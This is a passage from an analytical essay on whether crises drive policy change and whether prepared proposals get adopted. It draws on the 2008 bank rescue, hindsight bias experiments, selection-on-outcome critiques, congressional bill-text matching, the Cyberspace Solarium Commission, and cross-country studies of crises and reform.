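According to Jester and colleagues, officials designed the capital programme between 3 and 13 October, and its terms were new. They offered to buy non-voting preferred shares worth between 1 and 3 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets, up to $25 billion. The shares paid a dividend of 5 per cent for five years and 9 per cent after that, to encourage banks to buy them back. Earlier rescue plans had taken over only failing or weak banks. This one was open to healthy banks that qualified, so that taking the money would not mark a bank as weak. Officials dropped an early requirement that private investors match the government's money because hardly anyone was buying bank shares. The measure counts as prepared if it is defined as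 "the government buys stakes in banks", but as improvised if it is defined by these terms.

### Reading old documents with the ending in mind

McCormick writes that the spring memo "formed the bones" of TARP. Anyone who knows what happened in October can easily reach that conclusion. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reports experiments, first published in 1975, that measured how much knowing the outcome changes people's judgement of what came before it.

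Fischhoff gave Israeli students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible outcomes. One group estimated how likely each outcome was. Four other groups did the same after reading an extra sentence with the event's supposed ending, which was different for each group and so false for three of them. In one version, students who were not told the ending gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average. Those told that the British had won gave it 57 per cent, although Fischhoff had asked them to judge from the same passage.

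He ran six versions of the experiment with four different events. In all 24 comparisons of this kind, the reported outcome seemed more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Being told an outcome also affected which facts the students considered relevant. On a seven-point scale, one group that had not been told the ending rated the relevance of British officers learning caution "only after sharp reverses" at 4.3. Students told of a British victory rated it at 5.8, and those told of a Gurkha victory rated it at 4.1.

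Asking people to ignore the ending did not help much. Fischhoff had another 80 students read an ending and then answer as they would have without it, but their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. When he asked 94 others to guess what uninformed students had answered, those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three later attempts to repeat the experiments, with mixed results. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found a clear effect of 0.6 standard deviations. Pinto in 2024 and Seda and colleagues in 2025 did not find one. Both studies also examined symptoms of depression, and the atlas does not give their sample sizes. Fischhoff's figures may not hold for other people and other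 events, and none of the participants in these experiments was a professional historian reading a policy memo.

Fischhoff's finding about relevance is still a good reason for caution. He quotes the historian R. H. Tawney's complaint that historians make the existing order look inevitable by "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed". A historian who knows that the Treasury bought bank shares will notice that option in the memo at once. In April 2008 it was one of four options, and Jester and colleagues say that Paulson preferred buying mortgage assets. Swagel remembers thinking there was no chance that Congress would approve any of the four.

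### Selection on the outcome

When researchers study only cases in which the outcome they want to explain occurred, political scientists call it selection on the outcome, or on the dependent variable. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) took three well-regarded arguments based on such cases and tested whether they still held when she added other cases.

Geddes's simplest example concerned economic growth. Several scholars had noticed that Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico grew quickly while their governments kept trade unions weak, and concluded that controlling workers helps a poor country grow. Geddes scored developing countries from 1, for free unions and frequent legal strikes, to 4, for banned or wholly controlled unions or severe violence against workers. She then compared the scores with each country's growth in income per head between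 1960 and 1982.

The theory that repressing workers speeds growth seemed to fit East Asia, where repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth (r² = 0.56). In a much larger sample of developing countries it accounted for 7 per cent, and growth was if anything slightly lower where repression was higher. Slow-growing countries repressed their workers just as often, but studies of economic success had left them out. Geddes showed that evidence from the successful countries alone could not establish the theory. She did not claim to have disproved it, since other differences between countries might be hiding a real effect.

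Her East Asian result shows that a sample can be biased even if the scholar chose it without thinking about growth. Incomes in East Asia grew by 5.2 per cent a year on average, against 1.0 per cent in Africa, so choosing the region largely meant choosing fast growth. Students of policy can make the same mistake by studying all the proposals that reached a minister's desk. That sample includes rejected proposals, but it is still biased because it leaves out the ones that no minister ever saw.

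Geddes's example from Chile shows how a conclusion can depend on when a study stops. The economist Albert Hirschman had suggested that inflation would come under control as rival groups learned that their competition for income was futile. His evidence ended in 1961, when inflation in Chile was 10 per cent, after falling from 84 per cent in 1955 to 5 per cent in 1960. When Geddes extended the series to 1972, she found no sign that the groups had learned this. Histories of successful proposals also usually stop at a favourable point, when the law passes. If a proposal was available in three earlier crises and was not adopted in any of them, it has succeeded in one crisis out of four, but a history of the law may mention only the success.

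### When successes are the right cases

The third argument Geddes tested was Theda Skocpol's claim that military pressure from abroad helped to cause the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions. Geddes turned to Latin American countries with the kind of landowning class and independent villages that Skocpol's theory required. She looked for revolutions within 20 years of a lost war in which the country was invaded or lost territory. Of eight such defeats, only Bolivia's was followed by a revolution, in 1952, after it lost a war in 1935. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without a recent defeat.

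Dion (1998), in *Evidence and Inference in the Comparative Case Study*, replied that whether the seven defeats without a revolution refute Skocpol depends on what she was claiming. They do if she meant that a crisis of the state is sufficient for revolution, so that revolution always follows. But she can also be read as saying that a crisis is necessary, so that revolution never happens without one, in which case the seven defeats are irrelevant. The correct way to test a claim of the form "Y happens only if X does" is to select on the outcome, by collecting cases of Y and checking whether X was present in every one.

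Dion points out that Mexico and Nicaragua are the awkward cases for the claim that foreign threat is necessary for revolution. Geddes had conceded that a broader measure of foreign threat might cover both, but objected that it would also add dozens of threatened countries that had no revolution. Dion considers those countries irrelevant to a claim of necessity. He also found claims of necessity in the work on labour and growth, where some scholars had called controlled unions a prerequisite for growth.

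By Dion's logic, adopted measures alone can test the prior-existence claim, that what governments adopt in a crisis existed beforehand, because the claim is only about adopted measures. A single adopted measure that did not exist beforehand would refute the strict version, that all of them did. Testing the milder version, that most of them did, requires a fair sample of adopted measures, and gabsherm's three laws are too few. Even if only half of all crisis laws had a version prepared beforehand, three laws picked at random would all have one an eighth of the time, and gabsherm had no reason to pick at random.

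Dion's argument could also help test the crisis claim as Friedman originally worded it, since "only a crisis" states a necessary condition. But a researcher would have to collect large reforms of every kind and then check whether a crisis preceded each one. gabsherm's three laws can't test the claim because all of them followed an attack or a crash, which rules out finding a reform that came without a crisis.

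Case histories of adopted policies do not support the claim that preparation raises a proposal's chance of adoption. This differs from the claim that preparation is necessary for adoption, and testing it requires a comparison with proposals that failed. The advice to advocates depends on the claim that preparation raises the chance of adoption, so the case histories do not support that advice either. Even a necessary condition can be useless as advice. For example, every American law of this century passed through a word processor, but buying a word processor does little to improve an advocate's chances.

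Seawright reports in *Beyond Mill* that other scholars have disputed the early criticisms by Geddes and others, and that specialists in qualitative methods no longer give them sustained attention. That may be reasonable in their field, where many studies concern necessary conditions. But a study of successes still cannot distinguish the three worlds above, because they differ only in the proposals it leaves out.

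### What one good history can establish

Geddes herself thought studies of successes "ideal for digging into the details" of how things come about. Levy (2008), in *Case Studies*, similarly distinguishes case studies that test a hypothesis from those that generate one or probe whether it is plausible enough to be worth testing. The history of the bank rescue is useful for generating hypotheses and probing their plausibility.

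The spring memo gave the Treasury no text that it could send to Congress. But Swagel says that when officials looked for a way to stabilise the whole system in September, the options "were familiar" from that earlier work, and many of the same people were still in their posts. Jester and colleagues recall that they doubted buying mortgage assets would be enough, and therefore wanted the law to give the Treasury broad authority. After the law passed, officials could move to another option on the old list within days. Preparation can therefore work by making a choice familiar to the people who will later have to make it quickly, though this one case can't establish how often it does.

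The same history shows how a crisis might open the way for a proposal. In the Miller Center's *Financial Crisis of 2008 Oral History*, Paulson says that he and his colleagues knew from the collapse of Bear Stearns onwards that they needed more powers, but that no administration could have got them from Congress in the months before Lehman failed. The same Congress granted them in October, though only after the House had voted the bill down on 29 September and share prices had fallen by almost 9 per cent in a day. This fits Friedman's picture well. However, the Treasury never asked for the money in the spring, partly because it feared that a refusal would set off the panic it wanted to prevent, so Paulson's belief that Congress would have refused was never tested.

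These witnesses were also judging their own work. Swagel was an author of the memo, and Jester, Nason and Norton helped to design the programme they defend. Their accounts are most convincing where they admit something unflattering. Paulson told the Miller Center that he had warned President Bush in 2006 to expect a financial crisis, and that officials then worked through many scenarios but never considered the short-term lending markets through which the panic later spread. He still thought the exercise had been valuable, because it taught the people and institutions involved to work together. If he is right, some of the most useful preparation for 2008 produced no proposal, and a historian searching the archives for proposals that led to TARP would not count it.

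## Complete lists of proposals, adopted and passed over

To calculate a prepared proposal's chance of adoption, researchers need a list of proposals compiled without regard to which succeeded. Such lists are rare, and the best come from American politics, where legislatures keep the texts of failed bills. Nobody compiled them to test Friedman's thesis, but they can replace some of the guesswork about how many proposals fail and why.

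### Putting the failures back in

American states often copy laws from one another, which political scientists call policy diffusion. They usually study it through laws that spread widely. In one group of 23 such policies, the average policy had reached 29 of the 50 states. In *Policy Diffusion and the Pro-Innovation Bias* (2016), Karch, Nicholson-Crotty and colleagues measured how choosing widely adopted laws affects the findings.

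Researchers have used interstate compacts, which are formal agreements that states can join to deal with a shared problem. Each compact has a ready-made text, and the researchers could list all 43 that were open to every state. All 50 states had joined the original Interstate Compact for Juveniles, but only Illinois, Michigan and Nebraska had joined one on insolvent insurers. Twenty compacts had ten members or fewer, including five that never took effect because they had only one member.

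Karch and colleagues estimated how likely a state was to join a compact it did not yet belong to, and how factors such as the number of neighbouring states that had joined changed that likelihood. They fitted the same statistical model twice, first to the 19 compacts with at least 20 members, which resemble the policies in earlier research, and then to all 43 compacts. If studying only successes did not bias the results, the two sets of estimates would have been similar.

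The estimated effects differed greatly between the 19 successful compacts and the full list, which included the failures. Among the successes, the effect of neighbouring states was more than twice as large as in the full list, and the effect of a compact's complexity was more than four times as large. Other effects were underestimated among the successes. The number of states that had already joined, which may indicate how much later states could learn from earlier ones, had almost twice as large an effect in the full list. Professional associations' involvement in developing a compact had no detectable effect among the successes but clearly raised the chance of joining in the full list.

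Since the errors go in both directions, discounting every finding by the same amount won't correct a study of successes. The result for professional associations is the most relevant to Friedman's thesis, because organisations such as the Council of State Governments roughly follow his advice to develop a text and have it ready. Perhaps their help takes a compact from two members to 20 and matters little after that, in which case a sample that starts at 20 members would miss it. Whatever the reason, survivorship bias can hide a real benefit of preparation as well as suggest a false one.

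Karch and colleagues warn that compacts differ from ordinary laws. They also can't compare prepared proposals with improvised ones, because every compact offers states an existing text. Nor did they separate crises from calm years.

### Bills, proposals and provisions

The US Congress provides a much longer list. First Branch Forecast's *Do 218 Co-Sponsors Make a Difference?* (2018) counts 108,086 bills that members introduced between 1999 and 2016, of which 3,728, or about 3.5 per cent, became law. This rate is a poor estimate of a written proposal's chance of becoming law, because members reintroduce the same proposal many times and borrow from one another's bills.

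If a senator introduces the same bill in five successive Congresses (the two-year terms of the American legislature) and it passes in the fifth, the success rate is 20 percent when counting bills but 100 percent when counting proposals. Burstein, Froese and Bauldry (2005), in *Bill Sponsorship and Congressional Support for Policy Proposals*, therefore counted identical or nearly identical bills as one proposal, even across different Congresses. They objected that most research covered enacted bills, the last stages of the process and prominent issues. They drew a random sample of 60 proposals, including obscure ones, and followed each until it became law or disappeared. An advocate who wants to know how a proposal fares over many years needs this kind of sample, because it includes failed proposals in proportion to their number.

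Borrowing is harder to trace. The bill that became the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health reform, began as a few pages on mortgage subsidies for military personnel. The Senate replaced its contents, and the final 906-page law had nothing about mortgages. Anyone who traced the law by its bill number would wrongly identify the mortgage proposal as the origin of the health reform.

Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, avoided this problem by comparing the words of bills. They divided all 28,891 published versions of the 11,081 bills in the Congress of 2009–10 into 119,704 distinct sections. Of the 7.2 billion possible pairs of sections, they kept only those that shared at least five ten-word sequences, ignoring sequences so common that they were probably standard legal phrases. This left about 1.6 million pairs.

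They then scored each pair with the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which geneticists use to find similar stretches of DNA. Each matching character adds 2 points and each mismatched one subtracts 1. If one section has words that the other lacks, the gap subtracts 5 points, plus another half point for each missing character. The algorithm finds the stretch with the highest total and ignores the rest of both sections. For example, a stretch with 600 matching characters, 20 mismatches and one gap of 40 characters scores 1,200 − 20 − 25 = 1,155.

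Two of the researchers and an assistant read 3,400 of the matches to decide what score was high enough, and marked those in which both texts proposed the same policy idea. They defined a policy idea as a rule about what governments, companies or citizens may or must do. A threshold of 1,046 best separated these matches from the rest. The final method also required a word of legal command, such as "shall" or "must", and removed standard clauses, such as those ordering a report.

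In one match, a Senate bill of June 2009 required employers to give mothers breaks to express breast milk and a private place, other than a bathroom, to do it. The bill never left committee, but the Affordable Care Act contains the same rule in almost the same words. The matching text covered only 59 per cent of the bill's section and 55 per cent of the law's, so a method that compared whole sections could have missed it.

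Of the Affordable Care Act's 432 substantive sections, 312 (72 per cent) matched sections of 204 earlier bills. Only four of those bills became law themselves. A researcher who counted bills would record the other 200 as failures, even though Congress enacted something very similar to part of each. The label "passed-over" should therefore apply to a specific measure, whatever happened to the bill that contained it.

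The 72 per cent overstates how much of the law came from independent sources, because the 204 bills include the four main drafts of the health reform itself. Wilkerson and colleagues found that 124 sections, or 29 per cent, matched bills published before the first of these drafts.

They then extended the search to the whole Congress, leaving out subjects such as tariffs and public land, where bills follow a standard form. They found 2,474 shared policy ideas that linked 779 introduced bills to 136 laws. Those bills are about 7 per cent of all the bills in that Congress, twice the usual share that pass under their own number. The comparison is rough because the total includes the subjects they left out, but it suggests that counting only the bills that pass makes written proposals look less successful than they are.

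### What shared wording can show

In tests, the method found 97 per cent of the shared ideas that human readers had identified, but 35 per cent of the pairs it selected were false matches. Wilkerson and colleagues then improved the filter for standard clauses, but still considered false matches a concern.

Even a true match doesn't establish influence, as they acknowledge. Two members of Congress may have copied the same text from a lobby group, or one may have copied it from the bill that became the law, since most laws circulate as bills for months before they pass. For the breaks for mothers, there is evidence beyond the wording. Representative Carolyn Maloney had promoted the idea through several Congresses and said publicly that she had worked with Senator Jeff Merkley to get it into the law.

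The dates of the bills are a bigger problem for using these results to support Friedman. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which rewrote American financial regulation after the crash, shared 266 policy ideas with other bills, but every bill in the comparison dates from January 2009 or later, months after Lehman Brothers failed. The matches show that Congress assembled Dodd-Frank partly from bills that members introduced after the crisis had begun, so they aren't good evidence that it used ideas that were already lying around. Some of those bills may have repeated older proposals, but a search of one Congress can't establish how many did.

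The American government has published the texts of bills electronically since 1989, so a researcher could match Dodd-Frank against financial bills from before August 2007. This would show how much of the law existed beforehand and, more usefully, how many older measures Congress left out. Doing the same with measures that first appeared after August 2007 would give an adoption rate for each group, though the researcher would still have to allow for differences in who sponsored the measures.

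Text matching would also miss old ideas expressed in new words. The Affordable Care Act required most people to buy health insurance. Wilkerson and colleagues trace this rule back through a 2006 Massachusetts law and Republican bills from 1993, and quote Mitt Romney's statement that it came from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. None of these texts was in their collection. If the drafters in 2009 had completely reworded the rule, a search for ten-word sequences would not have found the match even if the collection had included the earlier texts.

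### A list that predates a crisis

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission provides a list with better dates. Congress created the Commission to devise a strategy for defending the United States against major cyberattacks. It published 82 numbered recommendations in March 2020, and their progress has been scored almost every year since. On 13 December 2020 the public learned that hackers had hidden malicious code in software updates from SolarWinds, a Texas company, and used it to enter the networks of American government agencies. The Commission's list predates that disclosure and therefore resembles a proposal register.

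Congress had already agreed to many of the recommendations before the hack became known. The House of Representatives put 11 of them into its version of the annual defence bill that summer, according to Defense Daily's *House's FY '21 NDAA Establishes National Cyber Director Position*. House and Senate negotiators published an agreed text on 3 December. FDD's *Congress Poised To Enact Unprecedented Cyber Defense Legislation* (2020) counts 25 recommendations in it. The Office of Senator Angus King's *Solarium Co-Chairs Welcome 26 Recommendations in 2021 National Defense Authorization Act* (2020), released on the day of the agreement, lists 26, but one of these only renewed the Commission itself.

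The bill did not become law until 1 January 2021, when the Senate voted 81 to 13 to override a presidential veto (Office of Senator Angus King, *NDAA Enacts 25 Recommendations from the Bipartisan Cyberspace Solarium Commission*, 2021). An override enacts a bill's text unchanged, so Congress had settled the wording of all 25 recommendations before the SolarWinds hack became public, but had enacted none of them. The hack may have won votes for the override, but it can't explain why the recommendations were in the bill.

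The figure of 25 is also somewhat high. The list from FDD, a Washington research institute, contains only 22 different recommendation numbers, because several provisions carry out parts of the same recommendation. The table in the National Security Archive's *Cyberspace Solarium Recommendations in FY21 National Defense Authorization Act* (2020) contains 21. Of the 26 provisions that FDD lists besides the renewal, 11 only order a study, an assessment or a report. In some cases the Commission wanted a study, but the provision titled "Establishment of an Integrated Cybersecurity Center" only requires officials to report on whether such a centre would help. Within nine months, Congress had agreed to 30 per cent of the 82 recommendations if the count is 25, or 26 per cent if it is 21.

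The later scores come from Ma and Montgomery (2025), in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*. They give percentages of the 82 recommendations, which correspond to these numbers:

| Year | Implemented | Nearly implemented | On track | Little progress | Major barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18 | 11 | 36 | 13 | 4 |
| 2022 | 25 | 23 | 22 | 10 | 2 |
| 2023 | 33 | 23 | 18 | 7 | 1 |
| 2024 | 39 | 26 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
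| 2025 | 29 | 28 | 14 | 9 | 2 |

The adoption rate was 22 per cent in 2021, 48 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025, so it depends heavily on the year of the count. Some successes did not last. The Biden administration re-established a centre for combining intelligence on cyberthreats, as the Commission had recommended, but the Trump administration announced its closure in August 2025.

If SolarWinds had made Congress much more willing to act, the number of implemented recommendations should have jumped soon after. It rose by seven between 2021 and 2022, then by eight and six in the next two years. The largest known batch had entered the defence bill before the hack became public. This is weak evidence against a strong crisis effect, because Congress probably took the easiest recommendations first, and keeping up the same pace with harder ones might have required more pressure. Other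 serious attacks followed in 2021, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of any one attack.

The list contains at least one clear example of a prepared proposal that a crisis didn't help. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission recommended that the House and the Senate each create a single cybersecurity committee to replace the many that share the subject, and its staff drafted the text. In August 2021, eight months after the SolarWinds hack became public, the Commission (2021) reported that the idea had met resistance and was unlikely to advance soon, but promised to keep it ready. Ma and Montgomery (2022), in *2022 Annual Report on Implementation*, put it in a category for recommendations that are "ready to be taken up if future crises spur action". In 2025 they reported that Congress still had no desire to adopt it.

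This is almost exactly what Friedman advised, and so far it has not worked. One failure proves little, but gabsherm cites the 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, which drew on the same Commission's work, as evidence that preparation succeeds. Any test of that claim should also count the proposed committees.

The Commission can't show whether its recommendations did better than other people's, because nobody has listed the rival proposals that Congress left out. FDD counts nearly 80 cybersecurity provisions in the same defence bill, so about two-thirds came from elsewhere. The Commission was also unusually well connected, with four members in Congress who sponsored its recommendations and steered them through. If its recommendations did succeed more often than other groups', its members' votes and contacts might explain this better than its early drafting.

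Its scores also warrant some caution. Mark Montgomery, who co-wrote both annual reports and the FDD article, has worked for the Commission and its successor project. The 2022 report counts a recommendation as implemented if Congress has put it into law, if officials have begun work towards it, or if there are definite signs that they soon will. Actions that agree with a recommendation count as progress even if the officials never read it. These rules are reasonable for tracking cybersecurity policy, but they inflate the Commission's apparent influence.

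### Commissions before and after a crisis

In *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels*, the political scientist Jordan Tama (2011) studies a larger set of more than 50 commissions on American national security over three decades. His opening example fits Friedman's thesis closely. In January 2001 a commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman warned of a direct attack on American soil, and almost everybody ignored it. After the attacks of 11 September, Senator Joseph Lieberman called them to testify and introduced a bill based on their main proposal. The Department of Homeland Security followed in November 2002. A congressional aide told Tama that the department would not exist without the commission.

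Another of his examples, the 9/11 Commission, fits the preparation claim less well, because it began work after the attacks and published its proposals in July 2004. President Bush and powerful members of Congress at first opposed its plan for a director of national intelligence, but Congress enacted it that year. Tama's *The Impact of National Security Commissions* (2012) includes the hypothesis that commissions have more effect if governments form them in response to a crisis. If that is correct, commission recommendations written after a crisis may do better than those written beforehand, which is the opposite of what the preparation claim predicts.

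FDD reports that governments fully adopt about 31 per cent of the recommendations from commissions that did not follow a disaster. The equivalent share for commissions after disasters would not settle the question, because they report while the public is paying attention. A fairer test would be to wait for a crisis and then compare the proposals left over from earlier commissions with those of the new one. That comparison would include the Hart-Rudman proposals and those of every other commission that had recently written about terrorism.

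### Issues chosen at random

Most lobbying never produces a commission or a famous law. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, therefore took a random sample of 98 issues on which people were lobbying the federal government and followed each for four years, whether or not anything happened. Baumgartner (2008) identifies 214 opposing sides and 2,221 important participants, of whom 40 per cent were government officials.

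About 60 per cent of the campaigns failed to change policy. The resources of the two sides explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure. This slightly weakens the suspicion that prepared proposals succeed simply because rich groups write them. As the Progressive Policy Institute points out in its discussion of the book, both sides often had a great deal of money, so a rich group's advantage may have cancelled out.

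The Progressive Policy Institute also notes that policy had changed on more issues after four years than after two, and concludes encouragingly that success becomes more likely the longer advocates work at it. Their total chance of success does rise over time, but it would rise even if persistence had no effect on the chance in any given year. With a constant chance of 12 per cent a year, 23 per cent of issues would change within two years (1 − 0.88²) and 40 per cent within four (1 − 0.88⁴). An advocate deciding whether to keep a proposal alive needs to know how much another year of work would add, and can't learn that from the four-year total.

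The sample also starts with issues that already had lobbyists, so it excludes proposals that nobody with a Washington office had taken up. Because the unit is an issue, a success may mean only that Congress did something about the subject, rather than that it adopted a specific measure somebody had drafted.

### What the lists leave out

Every list also includes only proposals that somebody chose to write down and show to others. A list of requests to Congress, for example, would omit the Treasury's bank-rescue memo of spring 2008, because officials held it back. Advocates and officials make this choice constantly, and they are most likely to withhold proposals they consider hopeless.

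Leaving out proposals that were dropped before publication makes preparation look more successful than it is. The Solarium Commission concentrated on recommendations with a clear path to implementation, although it kept a few that it expected to fail. If it had also prepared 40 measures and dropped them as hopeless before publishing its report, the 25 recommendations that Congress agreed to in 2020 would be 20 per cent of its prepared measures, not 30 per cent. The 30 per cent figure would be right for someone choosing among published recommendations, but too optimistic for someone deciding whether to start drafting.

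Proposals also disappear over time. Most ideas in Congress never become law, and members eventually stop introducing them. A researcher who lists the proposals available just before a crisis will therefore miss those whose backers gave up a few years earlier. If advocates prepare 100 proposals, abandon 60 during a long period without a crisis and see eight of the remaining 40 adopted when one comes, the list will show a success rate of 20 per cent, but only 8 per cent of the original proposals succeeded. Any judgement of Friedman's advice should take into account the work that went into the abandoned proposals.

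Researchers can recover some of the missing proposals from earlier stages of policymaking. Wilkerson and colleagues suggest matching bill texts with the model laws that interest groups circulate, which would add proposals that no member of Congress introduced. Commissions could publish the recommendations they considered and dropped, with dates and reasons. Ideas that people only mentioned in meetings are probably lost. Many of these were improvised, so lists are likely to overstate the success of improvisation as well, and nobody knows which of the two errors is larger.

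## Statistical comparisons of crisis and calm

A list of proposals from one Congress or commission covers too few periods of calm and crisis to test whether real change requires a crisis. Economists have assembled suitable data for whole countries, and other researchers have assembled it for natural disasters and for mass shootings in American states.

### Recovery without reform

Very bad economic figures usually improve the next year whatever the government does, because some of their causes were temporary. This is called reversion to normal. It can lead an economist who sees inflation fall after a crisis to credit a reform that had little to do with it.

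Suppose that normal inflation is 10 per cent and that half of any gap between actual and normal inflation disappears within a year:

next year's inflation = 10 + 0.5 × (this year's inflation − 10)

Inflation of 50 per cent would then fall to 30 per cent, and inflation of 1,000 per cent would fall to 505 per cent. The country in the deeper crisis improves far more, but it still has higher inflation afterwards, as it always will if reversion happens at a steady rate.

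*Do Crises Induce Reform?* (Drazen and Easterly, 2001) provides better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison because it compares what followed extreme episodes with what followed moderately bad ones. Countries that had suffered extremely high inflation later performed better than countries where it had been only moderately high, which a steady return toward the average can't explain. The same was true of the black market premium, the percentage by which the black market price of foreign currency exceeds the official rate.

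They found no similar pattern when they defined a crisis as a high current account deficit (roughly, a country spending far more abroad than it earns there), a high budget deficit or falling income per head. A study of inflation alone would therefore have confirmed the crisis claim, but a study of recessions alone would not. Credit Writedowns' *Do economic crises lead to policy reform?* (2011), a column on this research, puts the sample at more than 150 countries and calls the evidence "only mixed".

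Drazen and Easterly suggest that foreign aid may help explain the difference, because aid falls when inflation or the black market premium is extreme. If so, some governments may have reformed because they were losing aid, and a crisis that attracts aid may put less pressure on governments to reform.

The result for extreme inflation is still open to doubt. Hyperinflation may end sooner than ordinary inflation because people abandon a currency that rapidly loses value, and reversion would then not be steady. Better economic performance is also only indirect evidence of reform. A black market premium disappears when a government stops defending an unrealistic exchange rate. This is a real policy change, but it hardly requires a text drafted years earlier.

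Other early studies also found more reform after severe crises. *Crises, Reforms and Ideology*, a column by Fidrmuc and Mayes, cites work by Michael Bruno and William Easterly in which privatisation and more open trade tended to follow high inflation. It also cites a 2003 study by Hans Pitlik and Steffen Wirth that found a similar result for deep economic crises.

### Political crises

Friedman did not say what kind of crisis he meant. Campos, Hsiao and Nugent (2010), in *Crises, What Crises?*, compared economic and political crises in about 100 countries between 1960 and 2000, and measured how far each country had freed its trade and its labour market. They found that political crises were the more important cause of reform, even after accounting for the possibility that each kind of crisis could cause the other. In an earlier version of the paper, Campos, Hsiao and Nugent (2006) warned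 that the effects varied by region and even by the measure of crisis used.

This result fits Kingdon's theory, in which a change of government can open a policy window, at least as well as it fits Friedman's. Political crises often put new people in office, and new governments often arrive with plans, some of which might have gone ahead after an ordinary election. An attempt at reform can also cause a political crisis, which then appears to explain the reform.

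### Seventy countries, 1973 to 2006

In *Policies in Hard Times* (2021), Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion. They combined a well-known list of financial crises with seven International Monetary Fund (IMF) indices of economic policy. The crises were banking failures, defaults on domestic or foreign debt, and inflation of at least 20 per cent a year. Each index runs from 0 to 1 and rises as a government removes controls, such as those on interest rates, imports or foreign investment.

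Their statistical model was:

index = β × post-crisis + country effect + year effect + error

"Post-crisis" equals 1 in the year a crisis starts and the four years after it, and 0 otherwise. The country effect removes lasting differences between countries, and the year effect removes trends they share, such as the worldwide turn towards freer markets in the 1990s. β is then the average change associated with a crisis, and it should be positive if crises prompt market reforms.

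| Index | All countries | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 0.012 | 0.005 | −0.014 |
| Trade (tariffs) | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| Current account | −0.040* | −0.022 | −0.072* |
| Telecoms and electricity | −0.013 | −0.014 | −0.012 |
| Banking | −0.036* | −0.019 | −0.077* |
| Securities markets | −0.021 | −0.004 | −0.064* |
| Capital account | −0.050* | −0.028 | −0.080* |

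*An asterisk marks estimates that are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.*

No estimate is both positive and statistically significant. Given the published margins of error, an average rise of more than about 0.04 is unlikely for democracies on any of the seven indices. Some democracies surely liberalised after a crisis, but others must have stayed the same or become less liberal.

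After a crisis, autocracies restored controls, and their banking index fell by about 17 per cent of its average value. Anti-government demonstrations also became more common in autocracies, and their chance of becoming a democracy in a given year roughly doubled from about 2 per cent. Gokmen and colleagues infer that frightened rulers were protecting the businesses whose support they needed, though they can't rule out that rulers were trying to stop money leaving the country.

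They also checked whether policy had already been changing before the crises, since badly designed liberalisation can cause a banking collapse. They found little sign of earlier change in the indices that later fell, except in two years for the capital account. But when they allowed for how liberal policy had been before the crisis, the capital-account estimate for autocracies shrank from −0.080 to −0.021. Part of the apparent reversal may therefore be another case of reversion to normal, since the countries that had opened furthest had the most room to retreat.

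These findings count against the belief that crises favour free-market reform, but Friedman claimed only that crises produce "real change", which would include a dictator reimposing capital controls. Gokmen and colleagues looked separately at large movements in the indices and found that large falls became more likely after a crisis and large rises less likely. A test of Friedman's claim would have to count both rises and falls. The claim might pass, but much of the change that followed these crises was the opposite of what he wanted.

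The study also treats inflation of 20 per cent and 2,000 per cent as the same event. American inflation in the 1970s never reached 20 per cent, so the period that made Friedman's thesis famous would not count as an inflation crisis. Drazen and Easterly found their effect only at extreme values, so both studies may be right. Gokmen and colleagues had no direct measure of severity and used the number of overlapping crises instead, which did not change their conclusions.

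Calm periods were also scarce in these data, since about 56 per cent of the country-years fell within five years of the start of a crisis. Even so, the average indices rose in the years before crises and fell back when the crises began, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such policies are adopted only in crises.

### Disasters that changed little

Financial crises are hard to use in this kind of research because governments help to cause them, which is not true of earthquakes. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) used records of 10,976 natural hazard events in 85 countries to ask whether disasters lead to better policies for reducing future disaster damage. Over eight years, they found that neither the number of events nor their severity was generally associated with improvement. Daniel Nohrstedt adds,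 in Uppsala University's *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected* (2021), that this did not depend on a country's level of development or the type of disaster.

The sample averages about 129 events per country, so most of them can't have been national crises. Severity also depends partly on existing policy. Nohrstedt and colleagues measured it by deaths, economic losses and people affected, and a country that already enforces good building rules will lose fewer people in the same earthquake. It will also have fewer improvements left to make. Still, if disasters regularly led to reform, the worst-hit countries should have improved more than the others.

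In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland asked why some disasters get attention but no law. He compared how Congress and the press reacted to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Congress held hearings after hurricanes, but the witnesses talked mostly about relief for victims, and few organised groups pressed for laws to limit future damage. A community of seismologists and engineers had worked on earthquake risk for years and used each new earthquake to argue for their measures. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress passed an oil spill law it had debated for more than a decade.

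Birkland's comparison is some of the better evidence for preparation, because it includes disasters after which little happened. But he compared only a few subjects, and they differ in many other ways. For example, people can blame a company for an oil spill but not for a hurricane.

His definition of a "potential focusing event" is also useful for testing Friedman's thesis, because researchers can use it to identify a crisis without knowing whether a law followed. Such an event is sudden and fairly rare, it harms a particular place or group, and the public learns of it at about the same time as policymakers.

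### Mass shootings and gun laws

Mass shootings in the United States fit Birkland's definition closely, and fifty state legislatures can respond to them. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) collected 20,409 firearm bills from 1990 to 2014, of which 3,199 became law. They also listed 169 shootings in which at least four people died, leaving out gang crime and most killings within families. Their working paper, *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, appeared in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2020.

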